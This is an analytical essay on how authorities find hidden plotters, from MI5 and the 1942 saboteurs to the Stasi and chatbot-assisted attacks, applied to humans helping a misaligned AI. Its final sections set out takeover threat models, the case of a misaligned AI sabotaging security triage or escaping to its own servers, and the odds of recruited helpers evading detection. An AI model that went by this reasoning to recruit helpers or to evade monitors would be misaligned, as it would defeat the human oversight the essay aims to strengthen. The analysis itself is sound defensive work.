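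Ter Braak was much better at hiding. He took lodgings in Cambridge at the beginning of November 1940 and stayed free for about five months, although his identity card contained five gross errors. Masterman thinks Ter Braak never managed to contact Germany and killed himself when his money ran out.

Rainbow's case shows that even an ally of the authorities may hesitate to report a friend. Before the war he shared lodgings with a German called Gunther, who photographed factories on their weekend trips and admitted that he was gathering "commercial intelligence". Gunther left for Germany about a week before war broke out, and Rainbow told nobody about him. Masterman attributes this to friendship and some qualms of conscience. In January 1940 Gunther wrote to suggest that Rainbow take over the work. Rainbow began to worry about his own position, and only then went to the police.

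Changes at the border are the best evidence that something other than public hostility made the difference. In early 1940, when Britain was already at war, a German could still visit from the Low Countries to negotiate the sale of a patent bandage. After June, the only legal routes from the Continent ran through Sweden or Portugal, which made arrivals much easier to check. Masterman would not vouch for the period after the reconquest of France and Belgium, when traffic resumed. The public presumably disliked Germany about as much in all three periods, but he was confident only about the second, when the border was nearly shut.

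MI5 also had exceptional information from intercepted radio messages, which alerted it to new spies and showed whether the Germans believed its double agents. Masterman ranks the intercepts as the most important source for catching spies in that war, and Andrew calls the codebreakers' support for the double agents indispensable.

The agents themselves were often bad. More than 25 landed in Britain between September and November 1940, most by parachute or small boat. They were poorly trained, and almost none could have made radio contact without British help. Germany had based the agents' identity documents on details that Snow had supplied, so MI5 knew what to look for. Masterman credits "extraordinary good fortune" for much of the result, and warns that nobody should expect the same advantages in another war.

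Public hostility could also hinder MI5. A captured spy was useful as a double agent only if very few people knew he had been caught. MI5 also preferred to keep spies alive because even one who couldn't transmit could answer questions. But Masterman says some had to die, partly to satisfy the public that the country was secure.

The same country was much worse at finding Soviet agents. The art historian Anthony Blunt joined MI5 in June 1940 and passed many of its secrets to Moscow. He also ran another agent in military intelligence. Andrew thinks perhaps only one person in the wartime service suspected him, and Blunt did not confess until 1964.

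Unlike the parachutists, Blunt was British, had the right education and friends, and already held a trusted post. MI5 was looking mainly for Germans, and from June 1941 the Soviet Union was an ally, so the public was less united against his cause than against Hitler's. Someone who already works in a sensitive place and comes to sympathise with a misaligned AI would resemble Blunt much more than Richter.

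A hostile country can also deter people from spying, which a count of captured spies would miss. MI5 caught no German spies in 1918, but according to its own history, that year was probably more successful than 1915, when it did catch some. By 1918, better security and the execution of captured spies had made it hard for Germany to recruit anyone to work in Britain.

### The saboteurs of 1942

Eight German saboteurs landed in the United States in June 1942, six months after it entered the war. The FBI had all of them in custody within two weeks of the first landing, before they had damaged anything. They had spent or given away $612 of the $175,200 they brought.

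A Coast Guardsman nearly caught half of them on the first night. According to the FBI's account, *George John Dasch and the Nazi Saboteurs*, he was patrolling a Long Island beach, unarmed, when he met four men who had just buried their uniforms and explosives. He pretended to accept a bribe from them and reported them at once, but by the time a search party found the spot, the men had caught a train to New York. The other four landed unseen in Florida four days later.

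George Dasch, who led the Long Island group, then betrayed the others. He telephoned the FBI's New York office on 14 June and said he had recently arrived from Germany. Damn Interesting, a popular history site, says the agent who took the call was assigned to handle cranks and dismissed it as a prank. Dasch called again five days later from a Washington hotel, and this time agents came for him. He identified the other seven and suggested where to look for them. The FBI arrested the last of them on 27 June.

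The ABA Journal's *July 31, 1942* recounts how J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, claimed the credit. But without Dasch, the bureau would have had a description of four men on a beach and no clue to the Florida group.

Dasch may have thought the mission was hopeless and wanted to save himself before one of the others confessed. If so, American unity could have contributed indirectly to his confession by making success look unlikely. But his treatment would not have encouraged others to confess. A military commission sentenced all eight men to death. President Roosevelt reduced Dasch's sentence to 30 years in prison and reduced Ernest Burger's to life imprisonment. Burger had known that Dasch planned to confess. The other six were executed in August. President Truman freed Dasch and Burger in 1948 on condition that they leave for Germany.

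MI5 was more generous with Summer, who gave information about Tate partly because his interrogators promised to spare Tate's life. Tate then sent false messages to Hamburg until May 1945. People who think they will die whatever they do have much less reason to talk.

One of the Florida saboteurs, Herbert Haupt, was also taken in, by his father, Hans, who sheltered him in Chicago for six days. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Hans's treason conviction in *Haupt v. United States* (1947). Hans had helped Herbert buy a car and get a job at a factory that made parts for bombsights, where Herbert was supposed to gather information. Hans said he was present when Herbert told the whole story of his trip to Mexico and Japan and his return by submarine with large sums of money.

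The jury had to decide whether Hans Haupt sheltered his son Herbert out of love for him or sympathy for Germany. Witnesses had heard Hans say that the United States would lose the war and that he would kill his son before sending him to fight Germany. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to life in prison. Either motive would have been enough for him to take Herbert in. A saboteur doesn't need much public support if his family will shelter him.

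### When a minority sympathises

Militants in Northern Ireland had sympathizers in far more than one household. The Provisional IRA, which wanted to end British rule there, fought for most of three decades before its final ceasefire in 1997. In the 1983 general election, its political wing, Sinn Féin, won more than 100,000 votes, about 13 per cent of Northern Ireland's total. The IRA probably had a few hundred active members at the time, so there were hundreds of sympathetic voters for each one.

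Most of those voters would never have hidden a gunman, but he needed only a few who would. Fear can also protect militants among people who don't support them. Neighbours who disapproved had good reason to keep quiet, because the IRA killed people it accused of informing.

Community support did not keep informants out of the IRA. British agencies recruited many, including a British Army agent, code-named Stakeknife, who worked in the IRA unit that hunted informers. The organisation survived anyway because it could replace the people it lost.

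A small cell depends less on public support than a guerrilla movement does. Mao Zedong compared guerrillas to fish and the population to the water they swim in, which fits a movement that needs recruits, money and safe houses year after year. Greece's 17 November, with perhaps 15 members, survived for 26 years without ever attracting a popular following. Friends and brothers with their own jobs and homes can get by without sympathetic neighbours, so public opposition takes away less of what they need. A united public would therefore do more to prevent an AI's helpers from becoming a movement than to expose each of them.

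### Why do people close to a plotter stay silent?

Relatives and friends are often the first to know about a plot, and tips are among the most common ways the authorities find one. Researchers can rarely interview people who have had to decide whether to report someone close to them, so they describe an invented friend or relative who may be turning to violence and ask interviewees what they would do.

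Paul Thomas and colleagues used this method in Britain for a 2017 report published by CREST, a centre for research on security threats. They interviewed 48 members of the public, Muslim and white British, and 18 professionals such as police officers and teachers. CNA's *Empowering Bystanders to Report Concerns About Violent Extremism* (2026) summarises a similar Canadian study with 97 participants. The largest of these studies, *Obstacles and facilitators to intimate bystanders reporting violent extremism or targeted violence* (2023), covers 123 people in California and Illinois.

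Most participants in all three countries said they would eventually go to the police if the danger seemed serious enough. British participants gave concern for the person himself as their main reason, followed by a sense of duty to others. Nearly all of them would first try to talk him out of it or get someone close to him to try.

This is a humane way to handle a friend who has started saying alarming things, and it may well work, but it takes time. If an attacker makes his final preparations only days beforehand, his family may still be debating what to do when he attacks.

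Many participants doubted their ability to tell which signs were serious, and worried that a mistaken report could ruin an innocent person's life. One American was afraid of "blowing the whistle too early". People tended to wait for something definite, such as a date or a named target, by which point there might be little time left.

They also feared the consequences of being right. The person might take revenge, or attack sooner if he found out. The police might shoot him, particularly if he was mentally ill. The friendship would probably end either way, and some participants thought they would need counselling afterwards.

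Distrust of the police was a larger obstacle in the United States than in Britain. The American researchers asked people to rate how comfortable they would be sharing their concerns, from 1 (most comfortable) to 10. White participants' ratings averaged 3.6 for the police and 4.1 for the FBI, compared with 4.6 and 6.0 among other participants. People were more comfortable with mental health professionals, whose average rating was 2.9 across the whole sample. A few people said they would never call the police, mainly because somebody might be deported.

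Some of the barriers to reporting are practical. British participants wanted to speak face to face with a local officer, so they could judge his reaction and ask what would happen next. They thought the national anti-terrorism hotline was suitable only for emergencies. In all three countries, many people wanted to hear what had come of their report. These measures are cheap compared with more agents, but none of these studies tested whether they lead to more reports.

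### Would stronger hostility to the cause help?

Someone who hates a cause can still face all of these difficulties. A suspect's relatives have to judge whether this particular person is dangerous and what will happen to him, and their opinion of the cause doesn't settle either question.

The American interviews support this. Willingness to report was much the same whether participants considered a white supremacist, a religious extremist or an aggrieved employee with no ideology. If dislike of an ideology prompted people to report, their willingness should have differed more. The comparison is rough, however, because participants could choose between two scenarios and the researchers offered the white supremacist scenario only to white participants.

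School attacks are a better test, since almost everyone opposes them. ASIS International's *Most School Attackers Showed Warning Signs, Report Finds* describes a US Secret Service study of 41 attacks on American schools between 2008 and 2017. Most of the attackers had worried other people with their behaviour, but the shared opposition to school attacks did not lead anyone to report it.

People also overestimate how readily they would act on warning signs. The American study cites surveys from 2012 to 2014 in which more than 75 per cent of people said they would call the police about someone who was "talking about planting explosives". Yet in the American court cases described earlier, more than half of the bystanders who noticed warning signs took no action. Those signs were often vaguer than talk of explosives, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

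Even if unity persuaded everyone to report what they knew, family or friends would warn the authorities in 64 per cent of cases on Gill and colleagues' figures, leaving more than a third of plotters unreported. On the European estimate of 30 per cent, 70 per cent would go unreported.

Even those figures hold only if plotters keep talking as much as before. If they knew everyone around them would call the police, some would say less. Others might give up for lack of encouragement. That would be a benefit of unity, but it wouldn't show up in any count of tips.

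Strong hostility could also make relatives more reluctant, because it tends to bring harsher punishment. A mother can report her son more easily if she expects the police to get him help than if she expects a treason trial. The Southport attacker's parents kept silent because they feared that the authorities would take him away, even though he faced a much lighter sentence than Herbert Haupt received. A society frightened of AI takeover might well demand severe penalties for anyone who helped a misaligned AI, which could deter some of the best tips.

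### East Germany's informers

A government that can't rely on people to volunteer information can recruit them to report in secret. East Germany probably did this more extensively than any other modern state, through its security ministry, the Stasi.

DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports an estimate that the Stasi had 189,000 informers when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. An older estimate was about 174,000. East Germany had about 16 million people, so the newer figure means one informer for every 85 people, including children. Roughly 620,000 people informed for the Stasi over the life of the state, and it had about 91,000 full-time staff by the end. To match these ratios, modern Britain would need more than 800,000 informers and nearly 400,000 full-time staff.

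The Stasi had informers very close to the people it was watching. After the Wall fell, the dissident Vera Wollenberger discovered that her husband had been informing on her for years. Informers also led some of the new political parties of 1989. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* names Wolfgang Schnur, the chairman of Democratic Awakening, and Ibrahim Böhme, who led the East German Social Democrats.

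The Stasi still missed people who kept their plans within a small circle. Werner Stiller, an officer in its own foreign intelligence branch, secretly worked for West Germany and escaped there in January 1979. That July, a family tried to cross the border in a home-made hot-air balloon and came down just short of it. The Stasi found the balloon and asked the public for information about who had built it. In September the same family and another, eight people including four children, escaped in a new balloon.

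All this information also failed to save the state. The Stasi had informers throughout the opposition, but the protests of autumn 1989 involved far too many people for it to arrest, and the government lost the will to use force. Informers are much more useful for learning what a few people are planning than for stopping a whole population that has changed its mind.

Unlike a united society, East Germany had many people who disliked the government more than they disliked the dissidents. A popular government might have received more voluntary tips with far fewer informers. Not all the recruits helped out of fear. Chronik der Wende says that people who refused to inform, or who stopped, usually suffered no consequences, though they may not have known that when the Stasi approached them.

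Surveillance on this scale had drawbacks beyond the salaries. If each of the 189,000 informers wrongly cast suspicion on one person a year, the Stasi would have had 189,000 false leads a year, about 63 times the number of people MI5 was actively investigating in late 2021. East Germans also had to live knowing that a colleague or spouse might be reporting on them, and some learned in the 1990s that a colleague or spouse had done so.

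### What broad suspicion does to the search

People who are afraid of hidden enemies report many things that turn out to be nothing. The FBI investigated many allegations of sabotage in the United States during the Second World War and found no sabotage that an enemy had inspired. Every suspicious act that agents traced had another explanation, such as vandalism, resentment, boredom or children who wanted "to see what would happen".

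MI5 had a similar problem in Britain, where incoming information overwhelmed it at the start of the war, according to IBTimes UK's *Revealed after 70 Years*. An in-house history that Andrew quotes described MI5's organisation by June 1940 as chaotic. Fear of invasion was growing then, and reports from the public would have been most valuable if staff had had time to sort them.

Governments can respond to this kind of fear by treating a whole group as suspects. In 1940 Britain interned more than 20,000 people from enemy countries, many of them Jewish refugees from the Nazis. The United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes and into camps. In 1983 a federal commission reported finding no documented case of espionage or sabotage by anyone of Japanese descent on the West Coast. Both governments punished people who had strong reasons to help them.

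Suspicion can also make those who remain free less willing to cooperate. Muslims in the American interviews often said their community had felt targeted since 2001, and some feared that reporting a fellow Muslim would make them suspects too. One man was reluctant even to search online for advice. The British interviews gave only limited evidence that anti-Muslim prejudice discouraged reporting, so the effect seems to depend on how people expect the police to treat them. Interviews can't show how many real tips the authorities have lost this way.

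In August 1971, the authorities in Northern Ireland began to intern suspected IRA members without trial. They relied on poor and outdated lists, and many of the people they seized had no connection to the IRA. The conflict killed about 30 people in the first seven months of that year and about 140 in the last five. Violence was already rising, so internment can't account for the whole increase. But soldiers made nearly all of the early arrests in Catholic areas, where the people best placed to identify IRA members lived, and many of those residents became much less willing to help.

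## Does AI help those who hide or those who search?

A plotter with no friend to confide in can now confide in a chatbot. The chatbot won't call the police, as a worried mother or shop employee might, but the company that runs it usually keeps the conversation. AI can therefore help someone prepare an attack while creating evidence against him. It also gives security services new ways to search the information they hold.

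By late 2026, chatbots had made some plots easier to prepare, but there was little sign that any plot had succeeded or failed because of them. Security services have published too little to show how much AI has helped them.

### What have plotters used chatbots for?

ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. That is probably a small share of all plots, since Europol recorded 24 jihadist and 5 right-wing attacks and plots in the EU in 2025 alone. But the true number of plots involving AI is almost certainly higher, because investigators usually learn that a suspect used a chatbot only from his devices or from the company that runs it, and they don't always publish it.

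Some of the best-known cases fall outside ICCT's period or region.

| Case | What the AI was used for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Discussing a plan to kill the Queen | Police arrested a man with a crossbow in the grounds |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Research before blowing up a vehicle | The bomber died and seven people had minor injuries |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Research before bombing a fertility clinic | The bomber died and four people were injured |
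| New Delhi, November 2025 | Research by a cell aligned with al-Qaeda | A deadly explosion near the Red Fort |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Conversations about gun violence | Eight people killed |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Alleged planning of a school attack | Police arrested a teenager |

*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports the New Delhi finding, which comes from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist material.

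Nobody has shown publicly that any of these attackers would have failed without a chatbot. The Las Vegas bomber, for instance, was a serving special forces soldier and may not have needed one. Cases where a chatbot's refusal prevented an attack would be even harder to find, because a plotter who gave up after being refused would probably never appear in the records.

Organised groups may benefit more than beginners. ICCT describes research from Cambridge University in which militants from Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, reported using chatbots a lot to improve their weapons and tactics. A group like that has experienced members who can judge the advice, while a lone beginner may be unable to tell when it is wrong.

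Safeguards on AI models are uneven. Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related questions to 27 models and judged that a third of them gave useful help, according to ICCT. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five models failed the organisation's safety test, so the two figures presumably use different pass marks. Both figures measure whether a model will answer, not whether the answer would let somebody carry out an attack he couldn't have managed before.

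*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, September 2025) described terrorists' adoption of AI tools as relatively slow. One likely reason is that many attacks, such as those with a kitchen knife, need so little preparation that the attacker has few technical questions to ask.

Even modest help could matter if it saves time. In Kaplan's model, the odds of stopping a plot are proportional to how long the plot takes to prepare. A chatbot that cut preparation time by a third would lower the share of plots stopped from 80 to 73 per cent. Nobody has measured whether chatbots save plotters that much time.

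A chatbot can also replace an accomplice. Some plotters are caught because the person they try to recruit is an informant or undercover agent, and a plotter who gets the help he needs from a chatbot has less reason to recruit anyone.

### Leakage to a company

Plotters can now reveal their plans to software as well as to people. Jaswant Singh Chail, the man at Windsor Castle, exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he treated as a girlfriend, and revealed his intention to it. He told it he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. There is no public sign that anyone at the company behind the chatbot noticed before his arrest.

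An AI company's record of a plotter's conversations is complete and dated, unlike a friend's memory, and the company has no loyalty to him. But a friend knows whether he always talks that way, while the company may not be able to tell a threat from a joke or a crime novel. Models that people run on their own computers create no company record.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses automated systems to flag possible violence, and its staff review the flagged accounts. The staff can ban users, and they refer some cases to the police. In 2025 the company's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to Seek Your Sounds, a Canadian radio site.

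OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, so the number of correct referrals is unknown. The total is small by police standards, at about 70 a month worldwide. The FBI alone was documenting about 2,600 potential terrorism threats a month in the mid-2000s.

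The company also announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. When recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with any information that someone could misuse.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and killed herself.

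OpenAI had flagged her account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided the case did not meet its threshold, and banned the account. She kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic.

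OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the shooting. The day after the attack, it met provincial officials in a previously arranged meeting, and the province says the company did not mention its concerns about her. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. DW reports that the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

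Who made the decision is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, alleging that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The province's version relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

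The decision is hard to judge from outside without the conversations, which the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). But the threshold was clearly a poor fit for early warnings. An attack eight months away is not imminent, so a company that reports only imminent threats will usually not alert the police when they have the most time to act.

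A report might well have helped, because the police had information that OpenAI lacked. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from a Canadian policy institute, points out that the police knew about her mental health crises and the guns in her home. Talk of gun violence is much more worrying from someone in that position than from a stranger. The police could still have visited her, found nothing they could act on and closed the case, but they would have had a good reason to look again at the guns.

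### Should companies have to report threats?

Supporters of a legal duty oppose leaving such decisions to the companies. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* objects that American companies make them alone, with no Canadian regulator able to examine what they did. A company also has reasons unrelated to safety to stay silent, such as avoiding bad publicity. The B.C. government (2026) wants one national threshold for reporting credible threats, so that a warning would not depend on which chatbot someone used.

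CIGI objects mainly that companies lack context. They see fragments of language, often without knowing anything about the person's history or access to weapons. Even health professionals find threat assessment difficult. A company that is penalized for silence but not for mistaken reports will report too much. Emily Laidlaw, a specialist in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told CKOM, a Canadian radio station, that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

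Mistaken reports also do harm. OpenAI says it avoids excessive enforcement partly because a police visit can be distressing. People who have violent thoughts and want help may stop talking about them if they expect a chatbot to report what they say.

The lack of context is a weaker objection if the police can supply the missing context. A company doesn't need to know whether a user has guns at home if it can send the name to a unit that can check. The difficulty is the number of names. If a legal duty made OpenAI report a hundred times as many people as it did in the third quarter of 2026, that company alone would send about 6,700 names a month, more than twice the FBI's monthly total in the 2000s.

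A narrow duty therefore seems better than either extreme. Laidlaw told paNOW, a news site in Saskatchewan, that any law should protect users' privacy but require companies to inform the police when there is deep concern about safety. The law could reasonably require a closer look whenever a company bans someone for violence, since staff have already judged the case serious.

Canada's proposed Digital Safety Act, introduced in June 2026, goes less far. It would make companies report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). A regulator could then see a threshold like OpenAI's before an attack instead of after one. But Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue would push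 companies to monitor and disclose more conversations.

### What do the searchers gain?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to strengthen counterterrorism tools but also warns of surveillance risks. The most obvious uses are translating messages, sorting seized data, linking records and deciding which leads to examine first.

Machine translation lets an officer get the gist of a message without waiting for a linguist, but its errors can be serious. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them", and released him within hours. Machine translation has improved a lot since then, but a person should still check any passage that could lead to an arrest.

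Software that sorts seized data helps investigators when there is too much for people to read. Police who broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, collected about 115 million conversations. Software can pick out the few that mention a killing or a weapon for officers to read in full.

Linking records may be the most useful of the four for lone actors, because it doesn't require anyone to predict who will become violent. If the agencies had shared their records, a system that showed the Southport attacker's history to the constables on the bus within seconds could have led them to arrest him.

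Triage could save a lot of work. If software summarised each of MI5's 40,000 closed files so that an officer could assess it in ten minutes, one officer could review them all in about four years instead of 180. But officers still have to act on the results. A computerised review had picked out Salman Abedi well before the Manchester bombing, and faster software would not have helped unless officers had met sooner to discuss the result.

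These are estimates of what AI could do. Measured results from counterterrorism work are scarce, and the most impressive ones usually come from people promoting a tool. In 2018 the British government announced that software from a London company, ASI Data Science, could detect 94 per cent of IS propaganda videos while wrongly flagging about 50 of every million other videos. Even if those figures were right, recognising a propaganda video is much easier than recognising a future attacker, because the video is itself the thing to be detected.

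A useful trial would give some officers an AI tool and others the usual methods, then compare how many real threats each group found and how much time it spent on harmless people. No security service appears to have published such a trial.

### Why better classifiers still flag harmless people

The imaginary screen described earlier wrongly flagged about 50,000 people to catch 90 plotters. A classifier with a tenth as many false positives would wrongly flag 5,000, so one flagged person in 57 would be a plotter. With a hundredth as many, it would be about one in seven. That improvement would make an impossible caseload manageable, but most of the people flagged would still be harmless.

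It would also be hard to know whether the classifier was that good. A company can estimate the false-positive rate by testing the classifier on many ordinary users, but it has few known plotters to test the catch rate on. If a classifier had flagged 11 of 12 plotters, for example, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 per cent to almost 100.

More computing power can't supply information that isn't in the text. Two people may write the same angry message, and only one may later decide to attack. Even he may not know that he will when he writes it.

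### MI5's view

McCallum, the head of MI5, announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre in his speech on 13 October 2026. It is part of MI5 and uses specialists from three other public bodies, which deal with AI security, serious crime and cyber security. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's task is to "separate the bluster from the realities", and that McCallum wants it to give government a single assessment when departments might otherwise offer competing ones. MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and state threats.

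McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He did not say how many had tried this or whether AI made them more dangerous. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports his concern that fairly unsophisticated people could gain new capabilities if governments don't put effective safeguards in place.

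His greatest worry about misuse is biological weapons, though he said AI had not yet led to one. Constantin also reports a narrower view of that risk from Filippa Lentzos of King's College London. She is more immediately concerned about states and well-resourced groups, because AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for materials, equipment and practical skill.

McCallum also treated AI as a possible threat in its own right. He said human history offers no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) quotes him as saying that after 30 years in MI5 he is "not easy to alarm". A year earlier, according to the BBC, he called it reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

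On the day of the 2026 speech, OpenAI told members of Parliament that more incidents of AI systems going out of control might come to light. In early December, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI. The Associated Press's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) reports that she urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and keep humans involved in all key decisions.

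### If the AI is the adversary

The plotters in these cases mostly used commercial products, whose makers can give records to the police. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI approached the RCMP without being asked, though it acted too late. A misaligned AI would have no reason to report its own helper. Staff might still find the conversation in their records if the AI ran on a company's computers, but if it had escaped to computers it controlled, there might be no company the police could ask for records.

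The security services looking for the helper might also rely on AI to translate his messages and decide whether an officer should review his file. If that AI were misaligned too, it could deliberately pass over him. Officers would have trouble noticing that the omission was deliberate, because the hypothetical screen already misses ten in every hundred plotters through ordinary error.

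## Could a united society stop the few people willing to help an AI?

The answer depends partly on how many people the AI would need. Some writers on AI takeover think a few helpers would be enough, or that an AI would soon need none. Others think it would need so much help from so many people that it would fail. They are all describing systems that don't exist yet. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, an AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down.

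### How many people would an AI need?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early case that a small number of human helpers could be enough in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed AI systems no more capable than skilled people, and estimated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If these copies openly turned against humanity, he argued, people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need property of their own, which he calls an "AI headquarters".

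Karnofsky thinks AIs could get this property by recruiting human allies. The AIs might deceive or threaten them, or promise them better treatment once AI was in charge. The allies would buy or rent the site in their own names, so the authorities could find it very hard to notice anything wrong. Karnofsky doesn't say how many allies this would take, but a few people could rent a building and fill it with servers.

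Others think an AI would need helpers only briefly, if at all. Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he puts the chance of AI takeover by 2040 at around 35 or 40 per cent. In one of his scenarios, AI systems come to run the AI companies, much of the economy and a robot army, and then seize control together without needing any human accomplice. Ajeya Cotra, who also studies AI risk, argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* that every country's military will eventually depend wholly on AI, because nothing else could protect the country from other countries' AI.

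Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that once AI matches humans, the main limit on its influence will be physical, but he expects a rapid economic transformation to remove that limit. *Takeover Not Required*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI, claims that powerful AIs won't have to seize anything because people will hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically".

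Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that taking power by force would be much harder than this. An AI would have to capture existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armies not to fight. As a company commander in the US military, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and drones. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid, because people operate it and most of it is offline. He also doubts that the military will hand control to AI quickly, since its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Although an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, it would have to overcome all of them to succeed.

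*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) makes a similar objection to *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills nearly everyone once it has built enough factories. Kaveh thinks that moving the materials for a machine civilisation would take a long time and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack undetected. According to Scientific American, Vermeer's team at RAND began with the related hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out.

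Kaveh and Vermeer discuss extinction, not takeover, and Kaveh's point about detection applies better to an attack than to Karnofsky's headquarters. Neighbours and tax inspectors could see a building full of servers without knowing what it was for.

Steckler and Greenblatt disagree partly about timing. Human helpers would matter most while an AI could plan a takeover but still needed people to do the physical work. If armies and factories change as slowly as Steckler expects, that period could last for years, giving the authorities more time to find helpers but also the AI more time to recruit them.

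### What are the chances that enough helpers escape?

Suppose the authorities have an 80 per cent chance of catching each helper before he does what the AI needs, and that catching one doesn't change the chance of catching another. The 80 per cent is illustrative. It is near the top of the range of foil rates for recorded jihadist plots, but the authorities stopped only 26 per cent of known American spies from passing anything on.

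If the AI has ten helpers and needs only one of them to escape, it will probably succeed:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If it has three helpers and needs all of them, it will almost certainly fail:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

If the AI has 20 helpers and needs at least five, its chance of keeping enough of them is about 37 per cent. On average four of the 20 would escape, one fewer than it needs.

| Chance of catching each helper | At least 1 of 10 escapes | At least 5 of 20 escape | All 3 escape |
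|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 89% | 37% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 40% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

Even excellent detection is unreliable against an AI that needs only one helper to escape. Raising the chance of catching each helper from 80 to 95 per cent nearly eliminates the risk that at least five of 20 escape, but leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten does.

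The AI can also recruit more people than it needs. If it needs three different jobs done and each recruit has a 20 per cent chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one person escapes for every job is 0.8 per cent with one recruit per job and about 71 per cent (0.89³) with ten. A united society could therefore lower the AI's chances by reducing the number of people willing to help, even if it never got better at finding them.

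However, the authorities would catch 24 of those 30 helpers on average, and at least one of them would probably talk. If the plan depended on nobody knowing that the AI was hostile, a single arrest could ruin it while the other helpers were still free. For such a plan to work, the AI would need every helper to avoid capture. The chance of that is 20 per cent with one helper, 0.8 per cent with three and about one in ten million with ten.

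#### When the outcomes are linked

Real arrests are rarely independent, because one suspect often leads to others. Suppose the ten helpers work in five pairs, and the arrest of either partner always exposes the other. Each pair then has a 4 per cent chance of escaping, and the chance that at least one pair escapes is 18 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for at least one of ten helpers whose arrests are independent. But helpers who had dealt only with the AI couldn't name one another, so investigators would have to link them through its messages or payments.

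The AI's chances change if a single blind spot could hide all its helpers. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the authorities' methods catch every helper of this kind, and a 20 per cent chance that they catch none. Each helper still has an 80 per cent chance of being caught. But an AI that needs at least one of its ten helpers to escape detection now has a 20 per cent chance of success, compared with 89 per cent if each helper were caught or missed independently. An AI that needs all three of its helpers to escape also has a 20 per cent chance, compared with 0.8 per cent.

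A plan that needs several people can still work if one blind spot hides them all. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a blind spot, the plan has at least a 10 per cent chance of going undetected, however many people it requires. MI5 had roughly this kind of blind spot when it was looking for German agents and employed a Soviet one.

### How would helpers differ from terrorists?

Like terrorists, an AI's helpers would be rare, would hide their intentions, and would usually have relatives or colleagues who might notice something. A service searching for either group would have to sort through many harmless people. The evidence on tips and false positives therefore probably applies to helpers better than the evidence on how often plots are foiled, which depends on what the plotters are trying to do.

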